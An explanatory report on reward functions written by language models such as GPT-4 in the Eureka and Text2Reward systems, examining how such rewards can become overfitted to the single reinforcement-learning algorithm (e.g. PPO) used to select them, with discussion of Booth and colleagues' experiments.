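# Reward Code Written by Language Models and Tuned to One Reinforcement Learner

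## Reward functions, learners and the loop that writes reward code

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error. After each action, a piece of code called the reward function gives the program a number, the reward, and over many attempts the program learns to choose actions that bring a higher total. Traditionally, an engineer writes the reward function by hand, trains a robot with it, and rewrites it if the robot learns the wrong thing or nothing at all. In recent years, several research groups have used large language models to write this code instead. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write reward functions in Python, trained a simulated robot with each one, and kept the one that led to the best performance on the task.

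A search of this kind normally trains every robot with the same algorithm at the same settings. Suppose it tries forty rewards and keeps the one that trains best under Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. That reward may be good in general, or it may just suit PPO at those settings and do worse than one of the discarded rewards under another algorithm or different PPO settings. Serena Booth and colleagues documented this problem in 2023 in rewards that human experts had tuned by hand, so it is worth checking for in rewards that a language model writes.

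### The terms, on one robot task

In one task from Meta-World, a public suite of simulated manipulation problems, a robot arm has to press a button. One attempt, or episode, lasts 500 steps. At each step the program reads the positions of the gripper and the button and moves the gripper a little. The policy is the rule that turns those readings into a movement. In current systems the policy is a neural network. During training it usually assigns probabilities to the possible movements instead of always choosing the same one, so the same situation can lead to different movements.

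The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the total over the episode. Most algorithms use a discounted return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so early rewards count for more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%. A reward that arrives only when the button goes down therefore adds little to the discounted return from the arm's starting position, while a reward for moving closer counts immediately.

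Training also involves chance. The network starts with random weights, and the policy draws its actions at random from the probabilities it assigns. The seed is the number that fixes these random values. Two runs with the same reward and algorithm but different seeds can end with quite different policies, so careful researchers repeat each run with several seeds. Ma and colleagues, for example, trained five policies under each final reward and averaged their results.

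In this report, "learner" means everything used in training except the reward: the algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings such as $\gamma$ that a person fixes before training), the network, and the training budget.

The designer wants the robot arm to press a button. Meta-World has a success flag for this, and a natural task score is the fraction of test episodes in which the flag comes on. If the flag were also the reward, the learner would have almost nothing to learn from, because an untrained arm rarely presses the button and the reward would nearly always be zero. Reward functions therefore add intermediate terms, such as how close the arm is to the button or how far the button has moved.

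These terms help the learner reach the goal but don't measure whether it did. An arm that hovers beside the button for 500 steps can collect a high return from a closeness term and still have a task score of zero. Returns under two different rewards are also in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which reward is better. A reward search therefore needs the task score, which many papers call fitness, to choose between candidates. Benchmarks such as Meta-World usually come with a hand-written reward, called the reference reward, which is withheld from the language model during a search.

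### Two learners: PPO and SAC

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which learns in a cycle. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps. For each action in that batch, PPO estimates an advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than a value estimate for that situation had predicted. It then passes over the batch several times, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (commonly 20%) from its value when the data was collected. In the original tests on seven simulated robot tasks, dropping this rule lowered the average score from 0.82 to −0.39, on a scale where a random policy scores 0, although one task alone made the average negative. After the update, PPO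 discards the batch and the new policy collects another. If the reward code rewards pressing a button but the current policy never presses it, the current batch contains no examples of that reward.

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) keeps its data. In the version by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the algorithm stores each step in a buffer and updates from random samples of that buffer, including steps that much older policies took. One lucky press early in training can thus feed many later updates. A network called the critic estimates how much return will follow from a given action in a given situation, and the policy shifts toward actions with high estimates. SAC also changes what the policy maximizes:

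$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \,\big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is high when the policy spreads its choices widely. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of this entropy bonus against the reward, so the size of the reward matters. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged under the ordinary objective, but under SAC's objective at a fixed temperature it reduces the relative weight of the bonus. Haarnoja and colleagues added a procedure that automatically adjusts $\alpha$ toward a target entropy, and they report that it largely removes the need to tune settings for each task. PPO can also use an entropy bonus, though Schulman and colleagues left it out when they compared versions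 of PPO on robot tasks.

### The learner inside the objective

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the choice of a reward its formal statement. *Eureka* and later work on language models adopted it as the reward design problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the paper behind a benchmark for reward searches called BIRD, writes it as follows:

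$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, F(\mathcal{A}_M(R)) \,\big]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration and $M$ is the environment, here the arm, the button and the simulated physics. $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that learner $\mathcal{A}$ produces when trained in $M$ under reward $R$. $F$ maps that policy to its task score, and the expectation averages over randomness, including the seed.

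$F$ evaluates $R$ only through the policy that $\mathcal{A}$ learns from it. Replacing the learner therefore changes the function that the search maximizes, and may change the best reward. The 2009 definition reflects this by defining an optimal reward for a given agent $A$, written $r^*_A$. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, adds that defining the agent means committing to an architecture, an algorithm and all parameters. It counts the discount factor among the agent's parameters and keeps it out of the fitness. By this definition, PPO with $\gamma = 0.99$ and PPO with $\gamma = 0.95$ are different learners, each with its own best reward, so calling a reward "the best" is incomplete without specifying the learner.

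The 2009 experiments show how indirect the link between reward and task score can be. The agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness counted only the steps on which it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. Among 3,240 rewards, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalized thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, within a fairly narrow range. The setup differs from current practice in two ways. Fitness covered the agent's whole lifetime, so slow learning lowered the score, whereas *Eureka* scores policies after training. The experimenters also ran each reward over a grid of learning rates and exploration rates and credited it with its best result. Their comparison therefore depends less on one setting than a search that trains everything at fixed defaults, though it still involved a single algorithm,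 Q-learning.

Early evidence is mixed on how much the best reward depends on the learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three corridors and plans a limited number of steps ahead. They searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth, allowing a term that favors actions the bird has not taken recently. At depth zero the bird moves at random and no reward helps. At depth eight or more it can always plan its way to the worm, and the designer's own reward, one point per worm, is already optimal. At depths in between, the bird collected more worms with the tuned reward, in some cases at least as many as it would have with two extra steps of planning. The added term probably compensates for limited planning, so a learner that plans far enough ahead doesn't need it. Sorg and colleagues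 do not report testing a reward tuned for one depth at another, so the result does not establish that such a reward would do harm there.

In their last experiment, the learner had to swing up a two-link arm and was limited by how coarsely it represented the arm's position and speed. This time the search found approximately the same reward at every resolution, and that reward helped at all but the coarsest. Some differences between learners evidently don't change which reward is best. The formula allows for a reward that fits only one learner, but a designer can't use it to work out how often this happens.

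### One round of a reward search

Most systems that use language models to design rewards follow the same loop: write, check, train, score, select, revise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates this loop with an actual run of Eureka's method on the button-press task.

The round begins when the language model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code. In this run it wrote eight candidate reward functions. Each is a Python function that takes the current state and returns a number, usually a weighted sum of terms. The terms here had names such as "reach", "press" and "center".

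The next step is to check for broken code. BIRD checks that the code parses, has the expected inputs and outputs, and returns finite numbers when it runs for one step in the environment. All eight candidates passed, but a candidate can pass and still be useless as a reward.

PPO then trained one policy under each candidate for one million steps, or about 2,000 episodes. The reward was the only intended difference between runs. For Meta-World, the BIRD team runs PPO at a standard library's default settings, which they call "deliberately modest". They explain that a stronger learner solves several of these tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between candidates. So the choice of learner affects how much the candidates' results differ, as well as which candidate ranks first.

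In this run, the policy from the best candidate, A, succeeded in 89% of test episodes, and the policy from the worst, H, succeeded in none. These figures are good evidence that the wording of a reward can decide whether a given learner succeeds, but weaker evidence about A and H themselves. H failed with PPO at these settings within a million steps. It might have worked with more steps or with SAC, which reuses stored data. An unlucky seed could also have contributed, since each candidate had only one training run.

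Selection in Eureka is greedy: the search keeps A as the starting point for the next round and drops the other seven. (Some later methods keep a population of candidates or a search tree, so that a weak first score is not final.)

In the last step, the language model receives A's code and feedback on how each term changed during training, then writes a revised version, A′. For example, if the "reach" term rose early and leveled off while "press" stayed near zero, the model might give "press" more weight. A revision can also change the form of a term or add a new one, but the BIRD team suspects that later rounds mainly adjust coefficients, and that this is probably why each extra round helps less.

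The learner therefore influences the reward at two points. PPO's results determine which candidate survives, and its training curves guide the edits to that candidate. Ma and colleagues intended the second influence. They fed back the individual reward terms partly because a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm and its hyperparameters. In BIRD's standard protocol, a search runs five rounds of eight candidates and trains 40 policies. On the button-press task, all 40 scores would come from PPO at the same settings, so they could not distinguish a reward that works well in general from one that works well only with that learner.

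## What it means for a reward to be overfitted to its learner

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) defined overfitting a reward to its learner. They adapted the idea from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it performs better than another model on the training examples but worse on the wider range of cases.

### The definition

The definition starts from a learning context, which combines an algorithm, its hyperparameter values and an environment without its reward. A reward $r_1$ is overfitted to a set of learning contexts $D_1$ if there is an alternative reward $r_2$ for which both of these hold:

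$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_1, \mathcal{D}}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{r_2, \mathcal{D}}}[M(\tau)]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and $M$ gives its task score. $\pi_{r_1, D_1}$ is the policy trained with $r_1$ in the contexts $D_1$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of learning contexts, and $D_1$ is a sample from it. In practice, $\mathcal{D}$ covers every context in which someone may use the reward, weighted by likelihood, and $D_1$ contains those in which the designer tuned it. An overfitted reward leads to higher task scores than another reward in the contexts where the designer chose it, but lower scores on average over the rest of its likely uses.

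A learning context includes the environment, so the definition also covers a reward that suits one layout of a task and fails in others. If the environment stays fixed, contexts differ only in their learner, and the definition describes overfitting to a learner. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses the term in both senses.

A reward is overfitted to its learner if some other reward scores lower under that learner but better over a wider range of learners. A drop in score under a new learner is not enough to show this, because the new learner may be weaker, which would lower every reward's score.

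Whether a reward is overfitted therefore depends on $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose reward A leads to 90% success under PPO and 40% under SAC, while reward B leads to 80% and 70%. A search that uses only PPO picks A. If later training is split evenly between PPO and SAC, A averages 65% and B averages 75%, so A is overfitted. If nine runs in ten use PPO, A averages 85% and B averages 79%, so A is the right choice. The two rewards break even when three quarters of the runs use PPO. Anyone who claims that a reward is overfitted therefore needs to specify over which learners.

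The definition gives no rule for choosing $\mathcal{D}$, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for the order in which designers try things. They suspect that a designer who has tested a reward with one algorithm will next change a hyperparameter rather than the algorithm. If so, the learners trained with a reward soon after its design will mostly resemble the one it was tuned on, and less similar learners will come later, perhaps when other people use the reward.

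### When it does harm

A team that needs one policy for one robot arm might run a search, deploy the best policy and never train with the reward again. For this team, $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the search learner, so the two inequalities contradict each other and no reward can be overfitted. The winning reward might fail badly under SAC, but this would not affect the team.

That changes once somebody reuses the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 15 said their most recent reward had started at least partly from someone else's, for example one in a publication. Such a reward is often used with a learner its designer never tried. Even the original team may change the learner without thinking of it as a change. The training budget is part of the learner, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suspect in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that designers typically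 train for longer after settling on a reward than they did while tuning it.

Overfitting is more serious in benchmarks, because their rewards are supposed to be neutral. If the designers tuned a benchmark's reward with PPO, a comparison of PPO with SAC on that benchmark favors PPO, as Knox and colleagues point out. Ablation studies, which remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it helps, have the same weakness. If the reward was tuned to the full algorithm, a drop in performance may reflect the loss of that fit and be weak evidence that the component is useful. The choice of reward can also spoil comparisons between papers. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), a revised edition of the Meta-World benchmark, published results on the suite use two sets of reward functions with different designs and scales, so results from one set can't be compared with results from the other. Published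 scores therefore depend on the reward as well as the algorithm, though this isn't evidence of overfitting.

A project may also switch algorithms partway through. *FastTD3* (2025), a paper on an algorithm for training humanoid robots in simulation, describes such a case. The usual reward for a walking task, which the researchers believe had been tuned for PPO, produced a natural gait when they trained with PPO. Under FastTD3, the same reward produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unfit for a real robot. The researchers retuned the reward for FastTD3 and obtained a stable walk, but PPO trained slowly with the new reward and produced a gait that was too slow, because of the stronger penalty terms. The evidence consists of a few gaits that the researchers judged by eye, and they offer the explanation as a hypothesis, but the case comes from a realistic robot simulation and involves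 a reward that people use.

Some automated pipelines have the same problem by design. Booth and colleagues note that methods for automating reinforcement learning usually optimize the reward, freeze it, and then optimize other choices such as the network. Each later change makes the learner less like the one the reward was optimized for, so they suggest that optimizing everything jointly may work better.

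They advise practitioners to define the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a hyperparameter that helps a particular algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues similarly accept trial and error for a separate shaping reward, meaning extra terms whose only purpose is to speed up learning, and when watching the agent changes the designer's idea of the task. On this view, a reward that fits PPO is acceptable as long as anyone who passes it on also names the PPO settings and keeps the task score separate.

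### How common trial and error is

In the survey, 22 of the 24 practitioners (92%) had refined their most recent reward by trial and error. All 24 had designed a reward within the past year, and they came from the AI research divisions of two large companies and from two American universities. When the agent's performance leveled off too low, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters (respondents could choose both). Many of them were therefore changing the reward and the learner at the same time.

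Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and obtained accounts of how the rewards were designed for eight of them. In all eight cases, the designers started from a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. Booth and colleagues overstate this finding by applying it to all 19 publications, since there was no account for the other eleven. Both samples are small, but they agree, and nobody seems to dispute the point. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still cites the 2023 paper for the claim that trial and error is laborious and error-prone even for experts.

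### Ranking the same rewards under different learners

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments in an adapted version of Hungry Thirsty, a grid with food and water that Singh and colleagues used in 2009. They kept its task score, the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks, and it becomes thirsty again with 10% probability.

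A reward in this setting is four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. For example, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] gives a small penalty when the agent is hungry and a larger positive reward when it is not, regardless of thirst. The researchers drew each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and dropped rewards that plainly favor standing at the water and drinking forever, which left 5,196.

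They trained agents with each reward using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the return of every action in every situation. They varied the discount factor $\gamma$, which can change the best behavior as well as the speed of learning, and the learning rate $\alpha$, which sets how far each new experience shifts the estimates. They did ten runs of 2,000 episodes for each combination of reward and setting.

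A second experiment varied the algorithm. Neural networks take minutes to train, so the team used a smaller set of 107 rewards that human experts had written in a study described below. The team trained each reward with PPO, Q-learning, A2C and DDQN, ten times for 5,000 episodes. A2C is a relative of PPO that also learns from its current policy's data, and DDQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning that reuses stored experience.

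In both experiments, as in the 2009 work, the score was the total over all training episodes, so slow learning lowered it. A search like *Eureka* scores only the trained policy, so part of the effect that Booth and colleagues measured might not appear there.

To compare two learners, they ranked the rewards under each and computed Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often pairs of rewards fall in the same order in both rankings. A value of 1 means that every pair does, −1 that none does, and 0 that agreement is no better than chance.

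| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, $\gamma$ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, $\gamma$ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, $\alpha$ = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
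| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

These correlations are very low. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the rankings under two discount factors put about 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards in the same order, where chance would give 50. The highest correlation, 0.25, is between PPO and A2C, which work in similar ways. They were also the only pair of algorithms with the same best reward, which was the task score itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. But similar algorithms don't reliably rank rewards alike, since DDQN and Q-learning are also related and their rankings show no agreement. With only 107 rewards, chance alone can move these correlations by roughly 0.13 in either direction, so the small differences among the algorithm pairs mean little.

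Some rewards scored very differently under two learners. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 under DDQN and 107 under A2C. Over 5,000 episodes, that is about 46 steps without hunger per episode for DDQN and about one every 47 episodes for A2C.

### How much of this is noise

Two rankings can disagree because the learners differ or because ten runs are too few to rank the rewards correctly. One way to check is to rank all the rewards twice under the same learner, with new seeds, and see how well the two rankings agree. If their correlation were 0.9, the correlation of 0.07 between two discount factors would be strong evidence of a learner effect, but if it were 0.1, the same 0.07 would be almost no evidence. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes such a repeat, so we don't know how high the correlations in the table would be if the learner had no effect.

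The appendix contains reruns of selected rewards, which support both explanations. For the hyperparameter experiments, the team took nine cases in which a reward had scored very differently under two settings and trained with each reward 1,000 more times per setting. The gap persisted in all nine. For instance, the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] averaged about 99,000 at $\gamma$ = 0.99 and about 10,000 at $\gamma$ = 0.5, with a margin of less than 8,000 either way. Noise can't explain differences of that size, so some rewards depend heavily on the learner.

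The extreme case of DDQN and A2C replicated less well. In 30 new runs, the DDQN average fell from 232,055 to about 139,000, and the A2C average rose from 107 to about 15,000. The difference is still large and statistically significant, but it is little more than half the original. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because the team had picked this reward for its unusually large gap, and such gaps tend to be partly due to luck. The original averages probably reflect a real effect exaggerated by ten lucky DDQN runs and ten unlucky A2C runs.

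Ranking rewards on ten runs could also put the wrong one first. In the original ranking at $\gamma$ = 0.8, the best reward was [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5], and the winner at $\gamma$ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], was not in the top three. Over 1,000 new runs at $\gamma$ = 0.8, however, the first averaged about 88,000 and the second about 107,000. The second also matched the original winner at $\gamma$ = 0.5. So the original rankings had a different winner at each discount factor, but closer measurement showed that one reward did at least as well as the other two at the discount factors where they had won.

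Booth and colleagues emphasize that in 16 of their 18 comparisons of this type, the best reward for a setting significantly outperformed a top-three reward from another setting. The two exceptions are the comparisons just described. This reward performed well across discount factors, but the learning rate seems to matter more. At the higher learning rate of $\alpha$ = 0.25, it averaged about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for the best reward in that setting. Knowing which changes to the learner a reward can tolerate is more useful than classifying it as overfitted or not.

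The evidence has two further limits. First, each algorithm in the second experiment ran at one fixed group of settings, including its learning rate and network size, so a reward that failed under A2C might have worked under A2C at other settings. Second, all the experiments took place in one small gridworld, a limitation the researchers state. It is hard to say whether this understates or overstates the problem. The researchers note that a reward made of four numbers limited the opportunities for overfitting, whereas reward code for a robot arm can have many terms and weights to tailor. On the other hand, many of the 5,196 rewards were poor ones that no designer would consider, and disagreement about their order would hardly matter to a search that needs only the best ones.

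Together, the experiments show that changing the learner can turn a good reward into a bad one, but not how often this happens to the reward a search would select.

### Thirty experts and their rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. The participants came from four American universities and had research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning. Most were PhD students, but seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" is a fairly broad category here. In a one-hour session, each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and hyperparameters, trained at least three agents, and submitted the best combination. Those whose agents placed in the top ten received a $10 bonus. Participants tried about four rewards on average. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, though every available algorithm could learn from the plain task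 score.

To test for overfitting, the team trained new agents on every reward the participants had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at fixed settings instead of the participants' own algorithms. A participant counted as having overfitted if any rejected reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points under at least one of the three algorithms. Of 22 participants, 15 (68%) had overfitted. The 22 exclude eight others who had either tried only one reward or submitted one that was wrong even for the easiest layout. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

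This measure is looser than the formal definition. It doesn't require the submitted reward to have been better under the participant's own learner, so it can't distinguish a reward tailored to that learner from a bad choice made in a hurry. It also gives each participant several chances to be counted as overfitting, since one better reward under one algorithm is enough. The threshold of 20,000 points amounts to only four steps per 200-step episode, and one average changed by more than 90,000 in the reruns described above. Some of the 15 cases may therefore be noise.

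A stricter test in the appendix compares the average score over all three algorithms. This is close to the second inequality with $\mathcal{D}$ as an equal mix of the three, and it gives 11 of 24 participants (46%). This lower figure is probably the better one to quote, though it also leaves out the participants' own learners.

The study also found a different fault that is easy to confuse with overfitting. In 53% of cases, the submitted reward did not encode the task, because the behavior that earned the highest return was not the behavior that kept the agent fed. The team tested this with value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy directly from the rules of the grid. The result therefore depended on the discount factor, which each participant had chosen, but not on how well any of the three algorithms learned. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of participants had a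 valid reward, compared with only 47% when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty and subtracted 0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever. The researchers attribute such errors to scoring how good each situation is in itself without considering how those scores add up over 200 steps. At some point, 83% of participants did this. Changing the learner does not fix such a reward. A stronger learner would find the drinking policy more reliably, whereas a weaker one might miss it and, by accident, score better on the task.

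## Finding what a reward search held fixed

The participants in Booth and colleagues' study could switch algorithms between trials. A search run by a language model usually can't, because its designers choose a learner before the first candidate exists and keep it to the end. Anyone who wants to reuse the resulting reward needs to know what that learner was, and papers rarely describe it in one place. The algorithm may appear in the experiments section, the discount factor in an appendix, and the number of seeds per candidate in a paragraph on implementation. Five questions cover most of it:

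- Which algorithm trained the policies whose scores decided between candidates, for how long, and with how many seeds?
- What did the language model learn about that training before it revised a reward?
- Who chose the hyperparameters, and which reward were they using at the time?
- Does a score come from the end of training or from the best checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved along the way)?
- Did each policy start from random weights or from an earlier policy?

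### Eureka's search, step by step

Ma and colleagues run the loop described earlier for five rounds of 16 candidates. They use PPO to train one policy under each working candidate, at the benchmark's default settings for the task. To improve the chance of finding a good reward, they run the whole search five times from scratch, for a total of 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidates per task. According to an appendix, the main results use the best of the five searches, not their average, so each reported reward is the best of up to 400 candidates.

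The search tested each of these candidates with a single PPO run. A reward that needed a different discount factor, a longer run or a luckier seed lost, and GPT-4 couldn't use it later because the prompt contains only the latest winner and its feedback. The search is greedy, but it starts each round from the best candidate of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The program stores the best reward so far separately and returns it at the end, so a bad round can misdirect the search but can't lower its final result.

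The highest of 400 single-run scores will be partly due to luck. Averaging five new runs for the final figures reduces this effect but does not remove any fit to PPO, because all five use the same algorithm and settings as the search.

The final figures also depend on a choice of checkpoint. From each of the five runs, the team takes ten checkpoints at fixed intervals and counts only the one with the highest task score. A run in which the policy learns to open a door halfway through training and later forgets how still gets full credit. The search seems to score candidates similarly, since in two worked examples in the appendix the candidate's score equals the highest task score logged during its training. Someone who trains for a fixed time and deploys the last policy may get a lower score from the same reward.

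Ma and colleagues apply the ten-checkpoint rule to every reward they compare, but the rule could still favor Eureka a little. It takes a maximum, which helps a jagged training curve more than a smooth one, and they report that Eureka's rewards gave less smooth curves than the human rewards on the tasks with two robotic hands.

### What reward reflection passes on

Eureka calls the feedback it gives GPT-4 "reward reflection". It prompts GPT-4 to write reward code that returns each term separately as well as their sum. During training, the program logs every term and the task score at regular intervals. It then puts these values into the next prompt, along with the maximum, mean and minimum for each term and for the task score.

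The prompt also contains rules for reading these numbers. If the success rate stays near zero throughout, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes, GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it, because reinforcement learning cannot optimize it as written. If one term is much larger than the others, GPT-4 should scale it down.

For example, one candidate reward for a task in which a humanoid robot has to run had a speed term, the exponential of the robot's forward velocity, and a posture term, the exponential of its torso height. During training the logged speed term rose from about 1 to about 204, while the posture term stayed between 3.25 and 3.31. GPT-4 concluded that posture had little influence. It divided the velocity by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and added a penalty for energetic movements. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

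The first of these changes cuts the speed term from roughly 200 to roughly 3 at the speed the robot had reached. The imbalance that GPT-4 corrected therefore arose partly because PPO had taught the robot to run that fast. With a learner that had reached only half that speed, the speed term would have been about 14, and there would have been much less reason to rescale it. The posture term may have stayed flat because PPO could not improve posture, as the prompt's rule suggests, or because the torso was at a suitable height from the start.

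Ma and colleagues want this detail because a task score alone isn't enough to tell why a reward works or fails, and because a reward's effectiveness depends on the learner, for which they cite Booth and colleagues. They adapt the search to this dependence by giving GPT-4 detailed information about how the current algorithm handles each term. They could instead have taken the dependence as a reason to test the finished rewards with a second algorithm. With their approach, each revision may build more information about PPO into the reward, which is a drawback for anyone who reuses it.

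Reflection does help the search. When the team removed the individual reward terms from the feedback and kept only the task score, the average normalized score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. Some revisions probably fixed faults that would have hurt any learner, such as a term that was always zero, and others may have tuned the reward to PPO at these settings. The experiment can't separate these effects because the team again trained the policies with PPO.

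### A comparison on the human rewards' own settings

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine come with Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel, and the other 20 use a pair of robotic hands for jobs such as opening a bottle or passing an object. The researchers who designed each task also wrote a reference reward for it. Eureka's rewards outperformed these human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. On the normalized scale, training directly on the task score gives 0 and training on the human reward gives 1. The team limited each task's normalized score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks had extreme values.

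The 83% appears to include ties, so "at least as good on 83% of tasks" is the safer reading. According to the results section, Eureka matches or exceeds the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones, which makes 24 of 29, or 83%.

All of these comparisons use a PPO implementation that came with the benchmarks, with separate hyperparameters for each task. Ma and colleagues did not change these hyperparameters, which they note the benchmarks' developers had tuned to make the human rewards work well. This put Eureka's rewards at a disadvantage, and Ma and colleagues suspect it is why Eureka's training curves are less smooth. Eureka's rewards might have outperformed the human ones by more if the hyperparameters had been tuned for them.

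The handicap makes Eureka's result with PPO more impressive, but it doesn't make the rewards more general. Someone tuned the learner to suit the human reward, while Eureka made up to 400 attempts to find a reward that suited the learner, so both processes produced a reward and a PPO configuration that work well together. Switching to SAC would take away the settings chosen for the human reward and the learner used to select Eureka's reward, and the comparison doesn't show which loss would be greater. Under Booth and colleagues' definition of overfitting, the experiments establish the first inequality, that one reward beats another in the contexts of the search. They don't establish whether the second inequality, which concerns the wider range of learners, holds.

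In an appendix experiment, Ma and colleagues ran a new Eureka search on a humanoid in MuJoCo, a different physics simulator with differently structured code. The resulting reward led to a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official human reward. This shows that the search method works in more than one setting, but it doesn't test whether a reward carries over to another learner. The appendix does not name the training algorithm, and even if it wasn't PPO, the search evaluated its new candidates with that same algorithm. Testing whether a reward carries over requires training another learner with a finished reward, unchanged.

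The same distinction matters when later papers use Eureka as a baseline. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared its system, RDA, with a version of Eureka that trained every policy with SAC. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, policies trained on this version's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, against 74% for the benchmark's hand-written rewards. Eureka's procedure can evidently produce good rewards for SAC if candidate rewards are scored by training policies with SAC. But a reward described as "from Eureka" may have been selected using PPO in one paper and SAC in another.

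### Text2Reward: human comments and no ranking

In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 writes reward code from an instruction, such as "open a drawer by its handle", and a compact description of the robot and objects in the form of Python classes. The program runs the code and returns any error messages to GPT-4 until the code works, and a learner then trains a policy with the reward. People often group Text2Reward with Eureka because GPT-4 writes reward code in both, but unlike Eureka, Text2Reward doesn't train policies under a batch of candidate rewards and keep the reward that scores highest. A reward therefore can't be selected there because it happens to suit the learner better than other candidates do.

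GPT-4 revises the reward code in response to a person's comments. In an experiment on stacking one cube on another, the researchers gave the feedback themselves, looking only at a video of the trained policy and its learning curve, not at the code. After the first round, they commented that the robot stacked the cube but did not let go of it, and GPT-4 added a reward for letting go. After the second, the robot succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so they asked for a denser reward (one that gives more guidance along the way) to make success more reliable. The first comment is about the task and would apply under any learner, but the second is about how reliably this learner had picked up the task, and a different learner might have given no reason to make it. With two rounds of comments, the success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 started from an example reward for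 a related task, and by less when it started without one.

Before GPT-4 wrote any rewards, Xie and colleagues chose either PPO or SAC for each task, and set the hyperparameters, according to how well the human-written reward performed. They then kept that learner fixed for the generated rewards. This put the generated rewards at the same disadvantage as Eureka's, and extended it to the choice of algorithm. Even so, they did about as well as the human-written rewards or better on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

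The two algorithms were divided as follows:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Algorithm | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 10 | SAC | 0.99 |
| ManiSkill2 (robot arm, some with a mobile base) | 7 | SAC or PPO | 0.95 with SAC, 0.85 with PPO |
| MuJoCo (one-legged and four-legged robots) | 6 | PPO | 0.99 |

For ManiSkill2, the hyperparameter tables list both algorithms but don't show which one was used for which task. The stated rule also can't explain the choice of PPO in MuJoCo, because Xie and colleagues invented those six tasks, which include a backflip, and had no expert rewards for them. They judged success on these tasks by watching videos.

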